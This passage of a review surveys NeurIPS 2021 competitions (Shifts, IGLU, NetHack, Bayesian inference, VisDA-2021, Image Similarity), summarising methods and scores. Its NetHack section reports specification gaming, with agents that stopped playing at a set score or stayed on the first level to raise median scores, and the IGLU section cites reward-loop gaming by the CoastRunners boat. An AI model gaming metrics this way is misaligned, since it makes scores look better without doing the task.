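This ensemble reached an area of 1.141, compared with 1.335 for the baseline. Versions of Bondarenko's method took the top three places among 73 submissions, and the next team scored 1.158. Gaps this small may not be reliable, because the final leaderboard was open while teams were still submitting, a practice Escalante and colleagues advise against.

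Bondarenko argued that neural networks won because decision trees cannot extrapolate beyond their training data. The paper illustrates this only with a toy example, but the organisers' experiments give the idea some support. Single neural networks and single decision-tree models had similar errors on familiar weather, 1.62 and 1.60 degrees. On shifted weather the networks had the lower error, 2.40 degrees against 2.60.

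Those experiments also make the win look less dramatic, because Malinin and colleagues reached an area of 1.151, within 1 percent of the winning score, by combining their decision trees with an ensemble of neural networks.

#### Vehicle motion

Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer (2021) describe SBTeam's method in *Transformer based trajectory prediction*. The model receives the scene as an image with separate layers for roads, vehicles and other features. A transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of its input, condenses the image into a summary. The model then copies the summary five times and adds different random numbers to each copy to help turn them into five different routes.

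The team trained the routes and their confidences on essentially the same error that the contest measured, and trained the uncertainty score to predict that error. The method therefore targeted both parts of the contest score directly, without an ensemble. However, it learned to predict its errors only on dry Moscow traffic, so its uncertainty estimates may not be reliable elsewhere. The team published only combined scores, so the method's performance in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor is unclear.

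Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), who finished third, compared the top three with the baseline in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*. Lower is better in every column, and the distances are averages in metres:

| Entry | Area | cNLL | Distance weighted by confidence | Distance of the closest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBTeam | 2.57 | 15.68 | 1.85 | 0.53 |
| Alexey & Dmitry | 2.62 | 15.60 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
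| NTU CMLab Mira | 8.64 | 61.86 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 10.57 | 65.15 | 1.08 | 0.82 |

SBTeam cut both the area and the cNLL by about 76 percent, so better predicted routes could account for nearly all of its gain over the baseline. The third-placed team cut the area by 18 percent but the cNLL by only 5 percent, which suggests that most of its gain came from better uncertainty estimates.

The runners-up predicted routes slightly more accurately, but Postnikov and colleagues won first place because their better uncertainty estimates gave them a smaller area, by a margin of only 2 percent.

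SBTeam's routes also had a larger confidence-weighted error than the baseline's, at 1.85 metres against 1.08. One of its five routes was usually close to the truth, but the others could be far away. Such predictions are much more useful to a car that can plan for several possibilities than to one that needs a single best guess.

The runners-up, Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), described their method in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*. They represented lanes, crossings and past movements as connected lines instead of an image, which left out most of the irrelevant detail. One network predicted the routes, and a separate model estimated uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty generally grows as an input gets further from the training examples. They used only half of the training data and one graphics card.

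### Brain scans and cargo ships

After the contest, Shifts became an independent international project, according to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks in which mistakes can have serious consequences.

The first is to find damaged tissue in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. A model classifies every small cube of a three-dimensional scan as damaged or not. The training set had only 33 scans, from three French cities and the Dutch town of Best. The final shifted test used 74 scans from Lausanne, where the scanner and the annotators were different. The best baseline's overlap with the experts' markings, scored out of 100, fell from 71.4 on familiar scans to 59.5 on those from Lausanne.

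The combined score can favour a less accurate system, as it did with one of the weaker baselines. The researchers ran a network five times, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and averaged the results. On the Lausanne scans, this lowered the overlap score from 54.4 to 50.1 but improved the area from 9.71 to 7.89, because the uncertainty estimates became more informative.

The second task is to predict the engine power of a cargo ship from its speed, its load and the weather. An operator that underestimates the power could send a ship out with too little fuel. The data came from one ship over four years, and the researchers separated the test sets by date and wind speed. The date matters because marine growth on the hull gradually changes how much power the ship needs. The most accurate ensemble had an error of 1,243 kilowatts in familiar conditions and 1,895 in shifted ones.

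Ships rarely go fast in a storm, so a model may learn that bad weather means low speed, and a test on real voyages would not expose the mistake. The researchers therefore used a physics model to simulate 2.5 million combinations of conditions, including rare ones. An ensemble of simple formula-based models, the least accurate on real voyages, was the most accurate on the simulated data, with an error of 1,204 kilowatts against 1,427 for an ensemble of ordinary neural networks. But the neural networks had a slightly smaller area, 4.20 against 4.41, because their uncertainty estimates identified many of their errors.

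Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures what happens when people act on the uncertainty estimates. For example, it is unclear how to show a doctor the uncertainty of every point in a brain scan without distracting them. The error-retention curve avoids this problem because it is calculated as if the person always gives the right answer.

### Recent work on the driving data

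Researchers have continued to use the motion data. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) added a second training loss to the organisers' baselines to make the models' uncertainty follow their error more closely, which was similar to SBTeam's aim.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) returns to the problem of recognising unfamiliar scenes. It leaves a trained motion model unchanged and adds a component that predicts the second half of a vehicle's observed movement from the first half. Because the second half has already been observed, the system can measure the error immediately. It then calculates how much that error would change if the values entering the component's last layer changed slightly. A large change suggests an unfamiliar scene.

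This method ranked a shifted scene above a familiar one 71 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method and 51 to 53 percent for the 2021 baselines. Ranking by the size of the error alone was no better than chance, at 51 percent.

De Vita and colleagues came closer to testing for failures. In a driving simulator, they used the same signal to monitor a system that was choosing a car's actions. The signal predicted collisions one second ahead better than the other self-supervised methods they tried.

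## IGLU and four other competitions

### IGLU: building from instructions

IGLU, short for Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment, also used a Minecraft-like world, but its agents learned their goals from conversation. Two players share a building zone of 11 × 11 × 9 cells, with blocks in six colours. Only the Architect knows the target structure, but only the Builder can place and break blocks. They communicate by text chat while the Architect watches the Builder work.

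In *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) report starting with 509 conversations between human players, which other researchers had recorded with 40 volunteers. They then adapted a recording tool so that crowdworkers could play too, which added 47 completed games. These games contained 871 messages, of which 126 (about one in seven) were clarifying questions.

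An Architect agent had to write the next message, given the target, the unfinished building and the conversation so far. The main metric was BLEU, which measures how closely the message's wording matches what the human Architect wrote at that point. No team beat the better baseline, which scored 15.7 out of 100 when only single words had to match and 2.9 when longer phrases counted too. BLEU is a harsh test here because an Architect can describe the next step in many ways, and the score rewards only one of them.

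A Builder agent received the conversation and a view of the world. During training it earned 2 points for an action that brought the structure closer to the target and lost 2 for one that took it further away. It lost 1 point for placing a useless block and regained the point by removing the block. Placing and removing the same block therefore earned nothing, so an agent could not collect points by repeating a loop the way the CoastRunners boat did.

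The organisers ranked Builders by completion rate, which is 1 when the finished structure matches the target exactly and falls as more cells differ. They also recorded the average reward and the share of tasks an agent solved completely. An agent could build the structure anywhere in the zone and facing any direction, so the score ignored instructions about where to build.

The best baselines placed about 12 blocks correctly in an 18-block task. But the organisers trained each baseline on a single target structure, so it could place blocks correctly without understanding any of the conversation.

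Team Hybrid Intelligence won with a completion rate of 0.365. Its agent acted at random, except that it usually chose blocks in colours mentioned in the chat. The runner-up, NeuroAI, scored 0.34 with a much more ambitious system. One network predicted the target structure from the conversation, and another learned to build it through reinforcement learning.

Three judges then watched pairs of videos without knowing which agent was which, and gave the winner an average of 88 percent of the votes. This confirms the ranking but doesn't show that either agent followed instructions well, because the judges only chose the better of the two.

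The organisers wanted a Builder that could also ask questions when an instruction was unclear, but they considered this too difficult for 2021 and left it to later contests, so every Builder in the competition was silent. One difficulty is that a recorded conversation has no answer to a question the human Builder never asked, so testing such an agent requires a person, or a convincing simulation of one, to reply. Testing also requires a way to weigh the mistakes a question prevents against the trouble of answering it, as the assistant in the diamond-necklace example must do.

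Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022), in *IGLU 2022*, proposed a second round with the same overall goal, again divided into smaller tasks.

### NetHack: hand-written bots and neural networks

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from deep underground and escape with it. The game generates a new dungeon for each game, and a player whose character dies has to start over. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

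The contest had separate prizes for agents with and without neural networks, to encourage a direct comparison. The organisers ranked agents by games won, then by median in-game score. No agent won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. This was only a little better than a beginner's score, while human players who win the game average 6.98 million points.

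AutoAscend's program consisted of strategies that could interrupt one another. If a monster appeared while the agent was exploring, the combat strategy took over, and emergency healing could interrupt combat. In a fight, the program scored 34 possible actions with hand-written rules and chose the highest-scoring one. For food, the agent ate safe corpses first, then its rations, and prayed only when it was fainting from hunger.

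RAPH, the best entry in the neural track, also relied heavily on hand-written code. Its neural network handled fighting, while ordinary algorithms explored the dungeon and managed food and equipment. The best fully neural approach, from Kakao Brain, finished behind it. As with KAIROS in BASALT, programmers could code in knowledge of the game that a neural agent had to learn from rare rewards.

The scoring rule also affected how the agents played. The organisers rotated the starting character, and weak characters such as tourists usually died early. A team could raise its median by helping these characters survive, but gained nothing from improving a game already well above the median. Some agents therefore stopped playing once they reached a certain score, which saved time for other games. Others stayed on the first level, where weak characters were safer but often ran out of food.

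This was specification gaming by the entrants, because it raised their scores without bringing them closer to winning the game. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests reward milestones on the way to victory and encourage entrants to use the game's extensive online guides and recordings of human play.

### Approximate inference: copying an expensive reference

The Shifts baselines averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Bayesian inference extends this averaging to every possible setting of a network's weights, and settings that are more probable given the training data count for more. If two equally probable settings give a 90 percent and a 30 percent chance that a picture shows a cat, the averaged prediction is 60 percent.

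A real network has far too many possible settings to average over exactly, so researchers use approximations. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to test how good these approximations are. The organisers obtained reference predictions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws sample settings in proportion to their probability if it runs for long enough. This method normally takes too much computation to use on neural networks, but they spread the work over hundreds of specialised chips.

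For image classification, entries had two scores. Agreement is the share of test images for which the entry and the reference choose the same class. Total variation distance compares all the probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the entry and the reference give to class i. If the reference gives three classes 70, 20 and 10 percent and the entry gives them 50, 40 and 10, they agree on the most likely class but the distance is 0.2. A third score, the Wasserstein distance, compared predictions on regression tasks, in which models predict a number.

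Thomas Möllenhoff's team won. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) gives the results for the top three and for a later version of the winning method. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs, MedMNIST contains medical images, and the UCI data are for regression:

| Method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 TVD | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST TVD | UCI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
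| Winner, Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Second, Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Third, anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Later version of Multi-IVON | 78.2% | 0.204 | 89.1% | 0.097 | 0.075 |

The winner did best on the photographs and the regression tasks, while the runner-up was slightly closer to the reference on medical images. Even the best entry predicted a different class from the reference for about one photograph in five.

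IVON represents each weight by a bell curve instead of a single number. Earlier methods learned the centre and width of every curve as separate parameters. IVON gets the widths as a by-product of training, which halves the number of parameters to train, according to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023).

One set of bell curves describes only the weights near one solution, but a network usually has many solutions that fit the data well. All the winning entries covered several of them. Wilson and colleagues conclude that ensembles, which also combine several solutions, should not be seen as a non-Bayesian alternative.

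The organisers expected faithful approximations to make models more reliable in use. The contest's scores cannot confirm this, because they compare an entry with the reference and not with the correct answers, so an entry that copies the reference's mistakes scores better than one that corrects them. The same applies to the tasks with distributional shift, where a close match shows that the approximation still works, but its predictions are only as good as the reference's.

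### VisDA-2021: new styles and unfamiliar objects

VisDA-2021, the Visual Domain Adaptation challenge, tested image classifiers on a mix of familiar objects shown in unfamiliar ways and objects they had not been trained to identify.

*VisDA-2021 Competition* (Bashkirova, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which entrants trained models on ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The test mixed images from four other collections, including drawings and paintings, blurred or noisy photographs, and household objects in odd positions. It also contained some types of image damage that entrants had not seen during development. Entrants could train on the test images for two weeks, but without the labels.

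Accuracy measured how often a model named familiar objects correctly. Each model also gave every image a novelty score, and the second measure, AUROC, measured how well these scores separated unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent. Malinin and colleagues had objected to testing uncertainty this way in Shifts, because a model may handle unfamiliar data well. The objection is weaker here, since a model can't correctly name an object if the right name isn't among its options.

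Tayyab and Chua (2021), in *Pre-Training Transformers for Domain Adaptation*, won and published the scores of the top five entries before and after they adapted to the test images:

| Entry | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayyab and Chua | 56.29 | 56.29 | 69.79 | 69.79 |
| DXM-DI-AI-CV-TEAM | 25.70 | 48.60 | 62.43 | 68.29 |
| liaohaojin | 41.25 | 48.56 | 64.48 | 70.72 |
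| chamorajg | 0.07 | 48.49 | 50.00 | 76.86 |
| fomenxiaoseng | 40.22 | 45.23 | 60.43 | 78.76 |

The winners' scores are identical before and after because they trained only on ImageNet. The most accurate entry in a contest about adaptation therefore did no adapting. (The first scores from chamorajg are about what random guessing would give, so they were probably placeholders.)

Tayyab and Chua used a transformer called BEiT. They first hid 40 percent of each training image and taught the model to fill in the missing parts, which requires no labels. They then trained it to name the objects. To prepare it for unfamiliar objects, they added a category made of scrambled and noisy ImageNet pictures. The model was 83 percent accurate on ordinary ImageNet images and about 27 percentage points less accurate on the contest's test.

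It also had only the fourth-best AUROC of the five. According to CodaLab, which hosted the contest, the organisers ranked entries by their average place on the two measures, so the winners' 7.7-point lead in accuracy counted no more than the 0.04-point gap between the next two entries.

The two goals can conflict, as Liao, Song and colleagues (2021) found while developing the liaohaojin entry, described in *2nd Place Solution for VisDA 2021 Challenge*. They trained their network to represent ImageNet pictures and new pictures so similarly that a second network could not tell them apart. On the development data, this raised accuracy from 53.3 to 60.3 percent but lowered AUROC from 67.7 to 58.6, probably because making the representations similar also hides the signs that an object is new. The team then trained for a second stage without this requirement, which raised AUROC to 71.8 and left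 accuracy almost unchanged.

### Image Similarity: finding the source of an altered picture

When a social media platform removes a harmful picture, people may crop it, add text or paste it into another picture and post it again. Meta AI, then called Facebook AI, organised the Image Similarity Challenge to improve detection of such copies.

Entrants received a million reference images and 50,000 queries. One in five queries was an altered copy of a reference image, and the rest had no match. Entrants in the matching track could compare images by any method, but those in the descriptor track had to reduce each image to a list of 256 numbers. The organisers then compared images by the distance between their lists. A platform can search such lists quickly even across a huge number of images.

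The organisers scored both tracks by micro-average precision. They put all of a team's proposed matches into one list, most confident first. At each correct match they calculated the share of proposals so far that were correct, then averaged these shares over all the true matches, counting a missed match as zero. If there are two true matches and a team ranks them first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, for a score of 0.83. Using one list for all queries rewards confidence scores that are comparable across pictures, which a platform needs to apply a single cut-off.

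Schlauch reports in *Meet the winners of the Image Similarity Challenge* that VisionForce won the matching track with a score of 0.8329 and Shuhei Yokoo won the descriptor track with 0.6354. Another team, titanshield2, scored 0.7418 on descriptors but could not take a prize because it did not release its method under an open licence.

All the winners made altered copies of the training pictures and trained their networks to recognise them. VisionForce combined 33 networks and compared parts of pictures, which helped when a copy contained only a piece of the original. Yokoo moved each picture's descriptor away from those of similar training pictures, which made lookalikes easier to tell apart.

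*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) found that pasting a picture into an unrelated one was generally the hardest change to detect. VisionForce still found the source picture about 80 percent of the time when the pasted picture covered less than a fifth of the new one. Its system needed around 900 gigabytes to store data on the reference images, while a descriptor system needed about 1 gigabyte. Meta AI's *Detecting manipulated images* (2021) acknowledges that the contest's methods were often too demanding to run directly at full scale.

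The final test also included adversarial changes, which are small adjustments to a picture's pixels calculated to mislead a particular neural network. They had little effect, probably because the organisers had calculated them for networks other than the entrants'. This is weak evidence that the systems would resist someone determined to fool them. The contest's pictures were fixed in advance, whereas Meta AI notes that people sometimes submit different versions of a picture until one gets through.

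A later contest applied the same two tracks to video. DrivenData, which hosted both contests, reports top scores of 0.8717 for descriptors and 0.9153 for matching, up from baselines of 0.6047 and 0.4411. The matching track used a new metric because entrants also had to identify the copied segment of a video.
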